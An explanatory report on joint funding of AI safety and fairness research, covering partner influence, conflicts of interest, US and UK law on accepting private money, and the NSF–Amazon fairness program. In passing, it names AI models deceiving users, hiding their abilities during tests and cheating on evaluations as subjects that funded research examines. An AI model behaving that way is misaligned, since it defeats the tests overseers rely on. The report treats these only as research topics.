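# Joint funding of AI safety research by governments, philanthropies and companies

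## What joint funding is and where a partner can influence it

Joint funding, or co-funding, means that two or more organizations fund the same research program or project on agreed terms. One of them, the host, issues the call, organizes the review and is responsible for the awards. The call, which US agencies call a "solicitation", is the public document that invites proposals and sets topics, eligibility and criteria. The other organizations, the partners, contribute cash or in-kind support such as computing credits, access to an AI model or staff time. The host is often a government agency, and the partners are often foundations or companies.

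AI safety research studies how AI systems can cause harm and how to prevent it. Some of it tests whether a model will, for example, deceive its users or help someone break into a computer network. Another large part is alignment research, which the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes as work on how to build AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human oversight. One project on the institute's list, by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, tests a training algorithm whose behavior follows a known probability distribution, in the hope that developers could then predict what sort of model training will produce. Research on fairness in AI, which studies whether systems treat some groups of people worse than others, is a neighboring field with similar funding problems.

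### Grants, contracts and gifts

A plain grant has one funder. Under the U.S. Code (2021), a federal agency uses a grant to transfer something of value for a public purpose when it does not expect to be substantially involved in the work. If it does expect to be, it uses a cooperative agreement. The Department of Energy's *Grants/Contracts Differences* draws the same distinction. Under the U.S. Code (2022), agencies use a research contract mainly to buy property or services for the government's direct benefit.

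A donation to a university bypasses the agency. A company that endows a chair or gives money to a laboratory deals directly with the university, without necessarily going through a call for proposals, a competition or outside review.

Co-funding keeps the outward form of a public grant and adds a second paymaster. Researchers apply to an agency, experts assess the proposals, and the award carries the agency's name, but some of the money comes from elsewhere. How it gets to the researcher varies. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds research at universities, ran a program with Amazon on fairness in AI, and in the 2021 call NSF told applicants that each jointly funded project would receive two awards: an NSF grant and a separate Amazon contract or gift. Other funders use an intermediary, a nonprofit that holds or pays out money on their behalf. The Federation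 of American Scientists' *Philanthropy Partnerships Summit Report*, which covers a September 2025 meeting between NSF and 27 philanthropic organizations, recommends this route for cases where a foundation's own rules do not fit federal ones. (An agency also needs gift authority, the legal power to accept donated money, before it can spend a partner's cash itself.)

### What each funder hopes to gain

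Agencies want money from their partners, along with resources that are hard to buy. In explaining the Amazon program, NSF's *Supporting the Foundation of Fairness in AI* cites companies' datasets, computing capacity and in-house researchers, who know how people use AI systems. NSF also expected companies to apply the results faster if researchers framed their questions around real systems.

A foundation gains reach and legitimacy from joint funding. According to the Federation of American Scientists, philanthropic leaders at the 2025 summit valued NSF's peer review and its access to a national community of researchers, and offered flexibility and a higher tolerance for risk in return. One difficulty is that foundations tend to measure results over two or three years, while an NSF investment can take a decade or more to produce them.

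Companies gain outside research and reputation from joint funding. NSF's slide deck *TIP overview for Industry Partnership Summit* (2023) lists potential intellectual property and increased visibility among the benefits of partnership. Brookings' *How the National Science Foundation is taking on fairness in AI* identifies a larger benefit in the wording of the Amazon call. The call promised research that would broaden "acceptance of AI systems", and large technology companies would profit enormously from more public trust in AI. But the reputational gain depends on outsiders believing that the research is independent, so a company can have a selfish reason to accept strict terms, at least where the terms are public.

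### A $10 million program from first talks to published paper

Suppose an agency puts up $5 million for research on whether AI models hide their abilities during tests. A foundation adds $2 million, and a company that sells such models adds $2 million in cash and $1 million in computing credits. A partner can influence nine parts of this process: the topic, the wording of the call for proposals, eligibility, the reviewers, the final choice of projects, the conduct of the research, intellectual property, publication and renewal.

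The funders settle the *topic* in private. NSF describes four stages for its partnerships. The partners and NSF first look for shared priorities, then sign a memorandum of intent to collaborate. Next they "co-develop the program focus" and write a management plan, and then they announce the program. NSF says that the parties can generally sign the memorandum in under a month, though participants at the 2025 summit said their own memoranda of understanding took months. The management plan includes how involved the partner wants to be with proposals and awardees. In the imaginary program, the company might be happy to pay for better tests but much less willing to fund a study of how often its own product cheats on the existing ones. If the agency agrees to leave that study out, no later rule will restore it. Skeptics had roughly this worry about Amazon. AIwire (2019) noted that the company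 had a stake in any guidelines on AI fairness, and reported that NSF's promise to keep it out of selection had done little to reassure them.

A partner can next influence the *wording of the call*, which turns a topic into criteria. In the fairness call, NSF required every proposal to have a section on embedding innovations in real systems, returned proposals without one unreviewed, and asked reviewers to judge how well the applicants had done it. A purely critical study with nothing to build would probably have struggled. The call doesn't show which funder wanted the requirement, and outsiders generally can't see who asked for particular wording.

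*Eligibility* rules decide who may compete. NSF required lead investigators to have computer science expertise, so a sociologist without it could join a fairness project but not lead one. In the imaginary program, a rule that applicants must work on the company's own model would exclude anyone who wanted to compare it with a rival's. Eligibility rules can also restrain the partner. For example, NSF barred Amazon's employees and consultants from joining proposals in their Amazon roles.

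In merit review, outside experts assess proposals against published criteria. At NSF, a program officer usually picks three to ten reviewers for each proposal. A partner could suggest reviewers, sit on the panel, or just observe and read the materials. Whoever screens applications before the expert review also has a great deal of influence. In the first round of its joint fund for alignment research, the UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications and shortlisted 101 to go forward as full proposals for in-depth expert review, so about seven in eight applicants were eliminated before that stage.

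Reviewers only advise, so someone else makes the *final choice*. At NSF, a program officer makes a recommendation, a division director acts on it, and a grants officer commits the money. Suppose the panel in the imaginary program rates twenty proposals as worth funding but the $10 million covers only twelve, so someone has to choose among them. If the company may decline to pay its share of any project, it has a veto even if it never attends a meeting.

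A firewall is a rule that keeps a partner out of selecting, conducting or publishing the research it helps to pay for. Many public assurances are narrower than that. "Amazon will play no role in selection" closes off the reviewers and the final choice, and says nothing about the other seven points. (NSF did write further terms for several of them into the 2021 call.)

After the award, a partner can affect the *conduct of the research* through reports, site visits, advice from its engineers, or resources that it can withdraw. In-kind support matters more here than its size suggests. A company can end experiments that run on its model by cutting off access, but it has no such control over money the team has already received. It may also learn the results early. NSF let Amazon ask awardees for reports and meetings, but told awardees not to include non-public information in them.

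*Intellectual property* terms determine who may use the results of the research. NSF and Amazon required grantees to release code under open-source licenses and give both funders a free license to any inventions. Such terms give the public the software and the company outside research that it can use directly in its products.

A partner's control over *publication* can be a right to approve a paper, to delay it, or only to read it first. The fairness program allowed researchers to hold back data and software while they filed patents, and otherwise told them to publish promptly. Safety research has a stronger reason for delay than most fields, since a paper that explains how to get past a model's safeguards may reasonably wait until the company has fixed the flaw. But if a clause allowing delay has no time limit, a partner can also use it to suppress an embarrassing result.

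Finally, a partner can influence research through *renewal*, without needing a clause in the agreement. Researchers who hope for a second round know who is paying, and a company that disliked the findings of the first can decline to fund another. Governments may also stop funding. The Federation of American Scientists found that some foundation boards hesitate to join federal programs because Congress may not fund those programs from one budget cycle to the next. The UK AI Security Institute announced that applications for the next round of its fund would open in the summer, but later said on the fund's website, *The Alignment Project*, that a similar program in 2026 was unlikely.

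### Personal and institutional conflicts of interest

Medicine has the most developed vocabulary for what can go wrong at these points. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines a conflict of interest as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest, such as money or advancement, will unduly influence someone's judgment about a primary one, such as the integrity of research. The conflict exists whether or not the secondary interest affects anyone's judgment, so a person's assurance that it won't affect theirs does not resolve it. Outsiders usually can't check a person's motives, and the people competent to judge a decision may be able to do so only after the damage is done.

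A personal conflict of interest is one held by an individual, such as a reviewer who owns shares in the company whose model a proposal would test. Agencies have long had rules for such conflicts. NSF guidance from 2008 or earlier barred people without a waiver from reviewing a proposal if they or their spouse, minor child, business partner or employer had a financial interest in its outcome. A reviewer could also be disqualified if a close relative, recent collaborator or former student was among the applicants.

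The National Academies' *Institutional Conflicts of Interest* defines an institutional conflict as a situation in which the financial interests of an organization or its senior officials put the organization's main duties at risk. Gifts and grants from companies can create one. It gives the example of Amgen, which makes a drug that raises hemoglobin levels. Amgen was the founding and main sponsor of a National Kidney Foundation project on guidelines for treating kidney disease, and the project recommended a higher hemoglobin target, which meant larger doses and more sales. Excluding individual experts who held Amgen shares would not have removed the conflict, because the sponsor itself had a stake in the findings.

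In a joint program, the partner's support can create an institutional conflict of interest for the agency. A company that pays for research on its own products is pursuing its ordinary interest, but the agency owes the public an unbiased result and now depends on the company for part of the budget. In-kind support can also create a conflict. University guidelines quoted in *Conflicts of interest among committee members* list substantial gifts from a potential commercial sponsor, "including gifts in kind", as a source of conflict. Commentators can be in the same position as the agency. Brookings saw no reason to believe that Amazon's money had compromised NSF's independence, and disclosed at the end of its article that both NSF and Amazon were among its donors. Its argument may still be right, but readers have less reason to take it on trust.

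Institutional conflicts get less attention than personal ones, and researchers often conflate the two. *Institutional conflicts of interest in health-related research* (Haarmann, Kugler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 48 publications on research at institutions that provide health care. Of these, 94% discussed gifts, endowments or grants to the institution, while only 31% discussed prestige and reputation. The second figure seems low for this report's purposes, because reputation is a large part of what a company gets from a joint program.

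### Why a testing institute takes money from the companies it tests

Several governments have set up national AI safety institutes, including Canada, Australia and the UK, which calls its own a security institute. The UK institute is a research organization inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. My Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme* gives its mission as equipping governments with an empirical understanding of how safe advanced AI systems are. Much of its work is testing companies' models, sometimes before release, and reporting on what they can do and how well their safeguards work.

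The same institute hosts a fund for outside alignment researchers, the Alignment Project, whose partners include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. The case for taking their money is mostly practical. University researchers can rarely afford the computing this work needs, and the companies have it. The grants go to outside teams, not the institute's own testers. The institute would depend on the companies even without their money, because nobody can test an unreleased model unless its developer provides it. The UK government also aims to build public trust in AI technologies, as its *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* states.

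However, the money gives the institute a second reason not to annoy a company whose model it may have to criticize. OpenAI has pledged £5.6 million of the fund's £27 million, or about 21%. For comparison, the National Academies cite a US society of physicians that capped funding from any single health care company at 5% of the society's annual operating budget, and from all such companies together at 10%. The comparison is loose because the British figure is a share of one grant fund, not of the institute's whole budget, but it shows how cautious some medical bodies have been.

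OpenAI said that its contribution would not influence how projects are chosen, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*, from the news aggregator Particle.news. That assurance covers the grants but not the tests, where an institutional conflict of interest would do more harm. Two associations of American universities and medical colleges hold that the people who make financial decisions should be separate from those who make research decisions, a principle that fits the tests better. At a testing institute, whoever negotiates a company's contribution would then have no part in the report on that company's model.

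## How governments can legally accept private research money

An agency that has agreed on a program with a partner still needs a legal way to accept the partner's money. By default, US federal agencies can't keep donations. If a company sends an agency $2 million and Congress has not given that agency the power to use donations, the agency must hand the money to the Treasury, and its research budget does not increase.

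Officials who receive money for the government "from any source" must deposit it in the Treasury as soon as practicable. This requirement dates from 1849 and is now 31 U.S.C. 3302(b). According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, the deposit must go into the general fund, not the agency's own account. The money can then be withdrawn only under an appropriation, a law in which Congress permits spending. An official who keeps the money can lose their job, and may be personally liable if it goes missing.

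A companion rule forbids an agency to enlarge its appropriation from outside sources unless Congress allows it. No single statute lays this down. GAO derives it from the deposit requirement and two other laws, one that confines appropriated money to its intended purposes and another that stops outsiders from topping up officials' salaries. The reasoning is that an appropriation is also a ceiling. When Congress gives an agency $5 million for a program, it has decided how big the program should be. The imaginary agency in the previous section, which ran a $10 million program on $5 million of its own, would have broken the rule if it had simply banked its partners' $4 million in cash. (GAO's chapter on all this is from the mid-2000s, but GAO's *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2017) still listed it, with a 2015 update, as the most current material.)

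It is less clear how the rule applies to the other $1 million, the company's computing credits. In most of its decisions, GAO applies the rule only to money and leaves free services to a separate law on voluntary work for the government. GAO concedes that the logic is weak, since a neighbor who washes your car for free leaves you as well off as one who pays for the car wash. In 1991 it let private carriers install computers at the headquarters of the Interstate Commerce Commission to give access to electronically filed rates, but suggested that the commission's staff could not use them for word processing. In a 2002 letter, GAO said more broadly that an agency needs statutory authority to accept any goods or services for its own use. An agency would probably be safest if the company gave the credits directly to the university teams, because the agency would not receive them.

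Both rules protect Congress's control of spending. An agency can follow them and still take money from a company with a direct stake in the findings, so any firewall to protect the research has to come from the call for proposals or the agreement with the partner. Congress also loses some control whenever it grants an exception. GAO found that 41 agencies received $21.6 million in gifts in fiscal 1979, and warned that such money reduces oversight because it bypasses the appropriation process.

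### A gift to the agency

The United States as a whole has always been able to accept gifts, but an individual agency can keep one only if a statute gives it gift authority. These statutes differ a good deal. GAO notes that the State Department may accept gifts with conditions attached. The Defense Department may accept money even from foreign governments, but can spend it only as later appropriation acts allow.

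Under 42 U.S.C. 1870(f), the National Science Foundation (NSF) may receive and use donations made "without restriction" other than that the money go toward one or more of the agency's general purposes. Donors may specify a narrower use only when they give to a prize competition for basic research.

Donated money normally goes into a trust fund at the Treasury, and the agency spends it according to the donor's terms as far as the statute permits. GAO still treats it as public money, so the agency can use it only for its authorized work. In 1982, for example, GAO objected when officials spent donations on a breakfast for Cabinet wives. Whether other federal rules apply to the money depends on the particular statute. GAO let a commission for the Columbus anniversary keep its donations in ordinary interest-bearing accounts and ignore federal purchasing rules, but it required the commission building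 the World War II memorial to follow those rules.

A donor who wanted to endow a permanent AI testing program would face another obstacle, because GAO concludes that an agency probably needs specific permission from Congress to accept a gift that commits it to large future expenses. In 1932 the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, objected to a bequest to a naval hospital because the government would have had to invest the money and administer the fund forever.

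NSF receives modest sums from donations. Its donations account brought in $27.74 million in fiscal 2023, and the agency planned for $40 million in each of the next two years, according to its *Summary of FY 2025 Budgetary Resources by Account*.

### Intel and Capital One in the AI Institutes call

In August 2023 NSF invited proposals for new AI research institutes that would each receive $16 million to $20 million over four or five years. NSF's *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes* (2023) names three private partners: the chipmaker Intel, the bank Capital One and the Simons Foundation, a philanthropy that funds basic science. The Defense Department and the National Institute of Standards and Technology were also partners.

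Applicants chose among AI for astronomy, AI for discovering materials, and a theme NSF called "Strengthening AI", which overlaps with safety research. Applicants under that theme had to explain how they would build systems that understand the concepts they use, change their behavior properly when a non-expert corrects them, and act in line with human intentions.

Private funders supported the call through two legal routes. Simons made its own awards to the institutes. Intel and Capital One gave their money to NSF, which described their contributions as "annual unrestricted donations to the NSF for the purpose of funding Institutes" in a given theme. NSF then made the awards on its standard terms.

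Federal partners could take part in merit review, but the companies could not take part or observe. After the review, NSF could show a company the proposals still under consideration in that company's theme, along with the panel's summaries and the reviews with the reviewers' names removed. NSF would consider the company's views before making the final decision itself. This gave Intel and Capital One more input into the choice of projects than Amazon, which NSF had promised to keep out of selection entirely in the fairness program.

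A university whose institute received a company's money had to give that company a free, non-exclusive license to the resulting inventions, unless the company declined it. A company could not join a proposal in a theme it was funding, but it could join proposals in other themes. Once the institutes were running, a company could offer them software, data or its own employees as visiting researchers, and the institutes could refuse.

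NSF also let applicants to the Strengthening AI theme refuse a partner's money by uploading a one-sentence statement that they would decline any award containing that partner's funds. Applicants could refuse money from the Defense Department as well as Capital One, and military money may well have been the more common objection.

### How an unrestricted gift reaches a named program

The terms "unrestricted" and "for the purpose of" funding one theme seem to conflict, and the statute doesn't obviously permit such a donation. NSF's guidance to ordinary donors doesn't indicate that they may choose a program. NSF's donations page describes contributions as "an unconditional gift" that the agency will use for one or more of its general purposes.

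The exception for prize competitions suggests that donors cannot tie their gifts to a named NSF program. If they already could, Congress would have had little reason to let them tie gifts to a named prize. This makes it hard to accept the reading that the statute lets a donor name an AI program because AI research is among NSF's general purposes.

A better explanation is that the company and NSF have an understanding about the money but no legal condition on it. NSF describes their memorandum of intent as a broad document "signaling intent to collaborate and share resources". The company then donates without conditions, and NSF spends the money where both sides expected. In the AI Institutes call, NSF writes that the parties agreed on the donations "on the basis of a shared belief" in the importance of the program's goals, which fits this account.

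If NSF had spent Intel's money on unrelated research, such as glaciology, Intel would probably have had no legal claim. But Intel was giving annually, so it could have tried to stop paying. A donor in that position has less security than a party to a contract, but it still has some influence over how the money is used, even if the gift is called "unrestricted".

In practice NSF must keep track of whose money goes where. Otherwise it could not honor an applicant's refusal of a particular partner, or tell a university which company should get a license. (The drafting was less careful. One clause of the call assigns both companies' donations to materials research, while the descriptions of the themes have Intel supporting that work and Capital One supporting Strengthening AI. If the donations really were unrestricted, the slip should make no legal difference.)

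The prospect of free licenses to the inventions makes it harder to call Intel's donation a gift. GAO defines a gift as a transfer "without any consideration", which means that the giver gets nothing in return. It has held, for example, that a fee for filming a movie in a national park is not a gift. NSF could argue that the license comes from the university and that Intel may decline it, but this argument is somewhat weak, since the university grants the license only because NSF requires it to. Still, GAO has applied its definition flexibly before. It let the District of Columbia's courts accept telecommunications equipment as a contribution, although the company was providing it as part of a settlement in a rate case. The AI Institutes donations would probably survive a challenge for similar reasons.

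NSF also tells potential donors that it generally refuses money from anyone who does business with the agency or is trying to. Yet it allowed Intel to join proposals in the themes that Intel was not funding. NSF may treat negotiated partnerships as an exception, which the word "generally" allows.

### Parallel awards

The Simons Foundation avoided these questions by giving NSF no money. Under the call, each astronomy institute would receive two awards of up to $10 million each, one from NSF and one from Simons on the foundation's own terms. Each funder set aside up to $20 million, enough for two institutes.

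Simons and NSF make parallel awards, in which each funder signs its own agreement with the grantee. This works because the private money never becomes the government's. The Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Power Over Appropriations* notes that, under Supreme Court precedent, the Constitution's rule on appropriations does not apply to funds until they are deposited in the Treasury. Simons pays the university directly, so no official receives money for the government and NSF needs no gift authority. NSF and Amazon also made parallel awards in the fairness program.

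Most of the inconvenience falls on the researchers. NSF required astronomy applicants to write two non-overlapping budgets, one under federal rules and the other under Simons's rules, which include a separate policy on overhead costs. An institute also has to report to both funders, and its lead researchers attend an annual Simons meeting in New York as well as NSF's meetings. Federal audit rules cover only the NSF half of the funding.

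A parallel funder keeps more control than a donor does, because it is a party to its own award and can enforce the terms. It may also be able to veto the project by withholding its money, since a team that has planned a $20 million institute can't do the same work on $10 million. This control matters little when the funder is a foundation with no obvious commercial interest in how software classifies galaxies, but much more when it is a company whose own AI model the team would test.

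Many foundations don't know that they have these options. The Federation of American Scientists reported that most organizations at the 2025 summit with NSF had little or no experience with federal partnerships, and that participants wanted sample agreements and a "menu of mechanisms" showing how money can flow and which legal structures are possible.

### Foundations created by Congress

Congress can also set up a nonprofit to raise money on an agency's behalf. In 1990 it authorized what became the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health, which supports NIH, the main US funder of medical research. Under 42 U.S.C. 290b, the foundation is a nonprofit corporation and not a federal agency, so a company can give it money for one named study, with conditions that NSF could not accept. The foundation manages the Accelerating Medicines Partnership, which began in 2014 and in which NIH and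 drug companies jointly pay for research on possible targets for new drugs.

The foundation must arrange annual audits and open its records to the health secretary and GAO. These safeguards concern its accounts, and they did not prevent the scandal over an NIH alcohol trial that drinks companies funded through the foundation (described in a later section).

An agency has much less freedom to pass donations it has received to a private body. In 1976 GAO ruled that the Forest Service could not give donated money to a private foundation that would have invested it and used the income for purposes other than the authorized one, forest research facilities. In 1957, however, GAO had let a commission for Alexander Hamilton's bicentennial transfer donations to a private organization that would still use them for their authorized purpose, because the commission was about to close and someone had to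 administer its scholarships.

Where Congress has not created a foundation, a partner can still use an intermediary. Participants at the 2025 summit told the Federation of American Scientists that using one adds a layer of coordination, but that some of these arrangements had exceeded their fundraising or impact goals.

NIST may eventually get its own foundation. This would matter for AI safety because NIST houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's counterpart to the UK institute. *Effort to Create Fundraising Arm for NIST Advances in House* (Brazille, 2024) reported that an earlier bill was modeled on the foundations Congress had created for other science agencies. Lawmakers tried again on April 1, 2025, when senators from both parties introduced a bill that would direct NIST to establish a Foundation for Standards and Metrology (U.S. Congress, 2025). The foundation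 would help supplement NIST's funding, according to FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology.

The House version includes rules on conflicts of interest and on choosing board members. BillTrack50, a legislation-tracking service, reports that NIST could give the foundation up to $1.25 million a year from fiscal 2026, and that the foundation should be able to support itself within five years. The legislation seems to have moved slowly in both chambers. As of June 2026, Congress Docket's *Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness Act* page showed no action on the Senate bill since its introduction.

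### Cooperative research agreements

NIST can already work with companies through cooperative research and development agreements. Under 15 U.S.C. 3710a, a federal laboratory and an outside party agree on a specific research project, and each contributes staff, equipment or other resources. The company may also contribute money, and the statute lets the laboratory keep and use it, which the deposit rule would otherwise forbid. The laboratory may not pay the company. NIST used these agreements to bring companies and universities into the AI Safety Institute Consortium, which it launched in 2024 to develop methods for evaluating AI.

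This route suits work that a laboratory could not do without a company's models or engineers, but it is a poor substitute for a grant program. It requires no open competition among outside researchers and no merit review. The company is a collaborator from the start, so a firewall between it and the research would defeat the purpose. Publication can also be slower, because the laboratory may withhold commercially sensitive results for up to five years.

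### British and Canadian rules

UK departments must similarly pay their income into the Consolidated Fund, the government's main account, unless they have authority to keep it. Under *Managing Public Money*, the Treasury's handbook for public bodies, they should record the gifts, donations and sponsorship they receive, and they need Treasury consent for transactions that are novel or contentious. A fund that takes money from the companies a government institute tests might well count as both. Section 5 of the Science and Technology Act 1965 gives ministers the power to fund scientific research.

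A British department can therefore join a co-funded program without a new statute, provided the Treasury agrees where the handbook requires it. This is more flexible than the American system, but outsiders may find it harder to check, because they can't look up in a gift statute what conditions a donor may impose. A department can also avoid handling the partner's money. OpenAI, for instance, pays its share of the Alignment Project through Renaissance Philanthropy, a US nonprofit.

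CIFAR, a research charity in Toronto, has led the Canadian government's AI research strategy since 2017 and runs a federally funded research program for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. CIFAR issues the calls for proposals and makes the awards. Like other charities, it can accept a private donation for a named purpose, so Canada does not need to give a department special authority to accept gifts. The government keeps some control through its funding agreements. Under federal policy, an organization that receives a "contribution" must account for the money, and the government may audit it, though the right to audit would not necessarily extend to a company's donation to the same program.

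### The routes compared

| Route | Who holds the partner's money | Who signs the award | Which audit rules apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift to a US agency (Intel and NSF) | The Treasury, in a trust fund for the agency | The agency | Federal rules, with any exemptions in the gift statute |
| Parallel awards (Simons and NSF) | The partner, until it pays the grantee | Each funder signs its own | Federal rules for the agency's share, the partner's terms for the rest |
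| Foundation created by Congress (Foundation for the NIH) | The foundation | The foundation, or the agency if the foundation passes the money on | Annual audits of the foundation, with its records open to GAO; federal rules for money the agency spends |
| Cooperative research agreement (NIST) | The federal laboratory, if the company contributes cash | The laboratory and the company sign a joint agreement; there is no grant | Federal rules for the laboratory's spending |
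| Gift to a UK department | The department, if it has authority to keep the money | The department | *Managing Public Money*, and audit by the National Audit Office |
| Charity that runs a public program (CIFAR) | The charity | The charity | The charity's own audit, plus government audit rights over the public share |

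## The National Science Foundation and Amazon on fairness in AI

NSF and Amazon announced the Program on Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in March 2019. In *Amazon and NSF collaborate to accelerate fairness in AI research* (2019), Prem Natarajan, a vice president in the group behind Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, wrote that each side would commit up to $10 million over three years. He gave a commercial reason for the spending, saying that Amazon needed fair systems to keep its customers' trust.

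NSF issued calls in 2019, 2020 and 2021. According to Amazon, the first two rounds produced 21 grants. NSF (2021) announced 11 of these as the second year's awards, which leaves 10 for the first. NSF (2022) then announced 13 more, worth up to $9.5 million, although it had planned for 10 to 12 awards and $7.6 million. In all, the program supported 34 projects.

### What the researchers studied

Some of the research was about what "fair" should mean. An algorithm that advises judges on bail can be equally accurate overall for black and white defendants and still lead to more black defendants being jailed needlessly. Brookings describes this pattern in COMPAS, a widely criticized risk-scoring tool. One team in the program surveyed people about bail decisions, and respondents slightly favored an algorithm with equal rates of needless detention over one with equal overall accuracy.

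Other teams worked on particular uses of AI. Researchers at New York University planned a tool to find and reduce bias in prosecutors' decisions. A team at Bowling Green State University planned to generate explanations of the scores that juvenile courts use to predict reoffending, and then test whether young people and officials understood them. Drawing on economists' methods, a Harvard team wanted to judge systems for resettling refugees by how well they serve people's own preferences, because a rule that equalizes statistics between groups can leave the group it is meant to protect worse off.

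Brookings considered a project on crowd audits the most novel. Many users of an online service would install a tool, such as a browser extension, that records how the service treats them, and the researchers would pool the records. A single user who sees only low-paid job advertisements can't tell whether the cause is discrimination, but pooled records from a few thousand users might show whether it is.

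### How much Amazon paid

NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon* states that the budgets on its award pages include only NSF's portion, so their total leaves out Amazon's share.

Amazon published an amount for each of the 13 projects funded in 2022 but did not say who provided the money. The amounts add up to about $6.26 million, far below the announced $9.5 million, and ten of them are under the $600,000 minimum that NSF had set for a project's total budget. They are probably NSF's share alone. If so, Amazon's part of that round was at most about $3.2 million, or about a third of the total. Brookings, writing before the last awards, reported that Amazon was covering half of the program. Both figures could be right if Amazon paid a larger share of the earlier rounds, but the public record doesn't show whether it did.

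Six of the 13 amounts are within a dollar of $392,993. Six research teams are unlikely to have arrived at the same budget, so the funders may have used a formula to divide the costs. Because the award pages don't list Amazon's share, outsiders can't reconstruct the formula, check whether Amazon spent the $10 million it pledged, or compare the findings of projects that relied heavily on its money with those of projects that barely did. NSF did require researchers to acknowledge both funders in their papers, so readers at least learn that Amazon contributed.

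### What Amazon could see and do

Under the 2021 call, NSF ran the review alone. Amazon could not observe it and received no proposals. (NSF's later program on safe AI has a different rule on observers, described in the next section.) NSF told Amazon only how many proposals came in, how many organizations submitted them, and how many fell into each rating category. After choosing the winners, NSF gave Amazon the lead researchers' names, email addresses and institutions, along with NSF's budget figures, so that Amazon could prepare its own awards.

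Applicants wrote a single budget, which spared them the two separate budgets that the Simons Foundation's partnership required. After the selection, NSF and Amazon told the winners how the two would split the costs and asked for revised budgets. Applicants therefore could not know in advance how far their project would depend on Amazon.

The firewall may have a gap at this stage. NSF wrote that the two funders "intend" to support each selected project jointly, and that each would manage its own agreements "at its own discretion". It did not explain what would happen if Amazon and a winning team failed to agree on terms. A refusal by Amazon could have acted as a veto of the kind that parallel awards allow. There seem to be no reports that Amazon ever refused.

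No one could join a proposal in an Amazon role, but people whose primary post was elsewhere could still take part in that capacity. For example, a professor who consulted for Amazon one day a week could win an award as a professor, despite the personal conflict of interest.

After the award, Amazon could ask for reports and meetings, and it could also review projects on site. NSF could join the meetings, and it did not share its own project reports with Amazon. Each team also had to send someone to as many as two program meetings a year, one in Washington and another probably in Seattle, Amazon's home city.

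Researchers could ask Amazon's staff for advice, which they were free to ignore, and Amazon might take their students as interns. NSF stated that the staff would "not attempt to control or direct the research". These arrangements gave Amazon modest power, but a professor who hopes to place students there still has some reason to stay on good terms with the company, and no clause in a call for proposals can remove that incentive. In the same document, NSF pointed applicants to Amazon's own research grants as another source of funding for fairness research.

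### Who gained from the intellectual property terms

NSF and Amazon required researchers to release their source code under a permissive license such as BSD or Apache. Such licenses let anyone use the code, change it and build it into a product without publishing the changes. The funders ruled out "copyleft" licenses, which require people who distribute modified versions to share them on the same terms. The ban covered the best-known copyleft license, the GNU General Public License (GPL), and also its weaker variant, the LGPL, and the Mozilla and Artistic licenses.

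Suppose a university team writes a program that finds which accents a speech recognizer handles badly. Under a BSD license, Amazon could build the program into Alexa's software, improve it and keep the improvements secret. So could Google or a two-person startup. Under the GPL, a company that distributed a product built on the code would have to release the corresponding source code as well. (The difference is smaller for software that a company runs only on its own servers, because the GPL's duty to share applies when someone distributes the code.)

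The case for the permissive rule is that companies are more likely to adopt a fairness tool if they needn't open up their own software. NSF wanted quick adoption, and the rule gives Amazon's competitors the same rights to the code as Amazon. But taxpayers help pay for the original code and may never see companies' improvements to it. This is a particular drawback in fairness research, where outsiders often want to inspect how a company has measured and corrected bias.

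Researchers who wanted to contribute to an existing GPL project needed both NSF and Amazon to agree to an exception. Amazon could thus veto how some researchers licensed work that NSF was also funding.

The terms on inventions favored Amazon more directly. A university could own the patent on an invention, but it had to give NSF and Amazon a license that was non-exclusive, worldwide, royalty-free and sub-licensable. "Non-exclusive" means the university could also sell licenses to others, so a rival of Amazon's would have to negotiate and pay for a right that Amazon already held for free. "Sub-licensable" means Amazon could pass the right on, for example to customers of its cloud service, which might reduce what the university could charge them. The license was probably worth little on many projects, since a theorem about fairness or a set of survey results gives a university little to patent.

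### What changed between 2019 and 2021

NSF used the same review rules, reporting rules and intellectual property terms in its first call. Several other terms changed:

| Term | 2019 call | 2021 call |
|---|---|---|
| Total budget per project | $750,000 to $1.25 million | $600,000 to $1 million |
| Planned awards | 6 to 9 | 10 to 12 |
| Letter of intent | Required | Not required |
| Computer science expertise of the lead investigator | Expected | Required |
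| Applicants who also work for Amazon | No stated limit | Only through a primary post elsewhere |
| Software and computing from Amazon | Amazon could provide them, including prototypes | Amazon could refer researchers to publicly available software and other support |
| What researchers should not tell Amazon | Anything they did not intend to share widely | Anything they did not intend to share publicly |

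NSF's note on revisions mentions only the new budget range. The note compares the 2021 text with the 2020 call, so some of the other changes may date from 2020.

The new wording on software removed much of Amazon's ability to influence teams through in-kind support. In 2019 Amazon could have lent a team a prototype that nobody else had, and later withdrawn it. Publicly available software gives a company less control. The change to "publicly" closed a smaller loophole. Under the first call, a team could arguably have told Amazon about results that it was circulating among several companies but not publishing.

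NSF also broadened the description of the research to include social bias and "participatory design", in which the people a system affects help to design it. It gave face recognition, speech and language as examples of algorithms that needed more study. Amazon was selling a face recognition service that had already drawn heavy criticism, so naming face recognition arguably made room for research that could embarrass the company.

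All the changes concerning Amazon's role are in the direction its critics wanted. NSF did not explain the changes, so it is unclear whether the critics influenced them.

### The dispute of 2019

The first complaints came within a day of the announcement. Packt Hub collected researchers' posts on Twitter, including several by Nic Weber of the University of Washington, who had never seen a company's logo at the top of an NSF call. He accepted that companies had long sponsored federal research, but thought that advertising openly in a call was new and dangerous. Patrick Shafto asked what Amazon's role in fairness was supposed to be, and suggested that its involvement in an ordinary machine learning program would have been less troubling, though still dubious.

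Some of the criticism was factually wrong. Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the technology industry, wrote that Amazon would review applications, but NSF had explicitly ruled this out.

Amazon's record made the reaction more critical. VentureBeat's *AI Weekly* recalled that MIT researchers had found Amazon's face recognition service, Rekognition, unreliable at determining the sex of people with darker skin in some scenarios. In a test by the American Civil Liberties Union, Rekognition had also wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with mugshots from a set of 25,000. Amazon disputed the MIT findings and said its own tests of a newer version had found no difference between ethnic groups.

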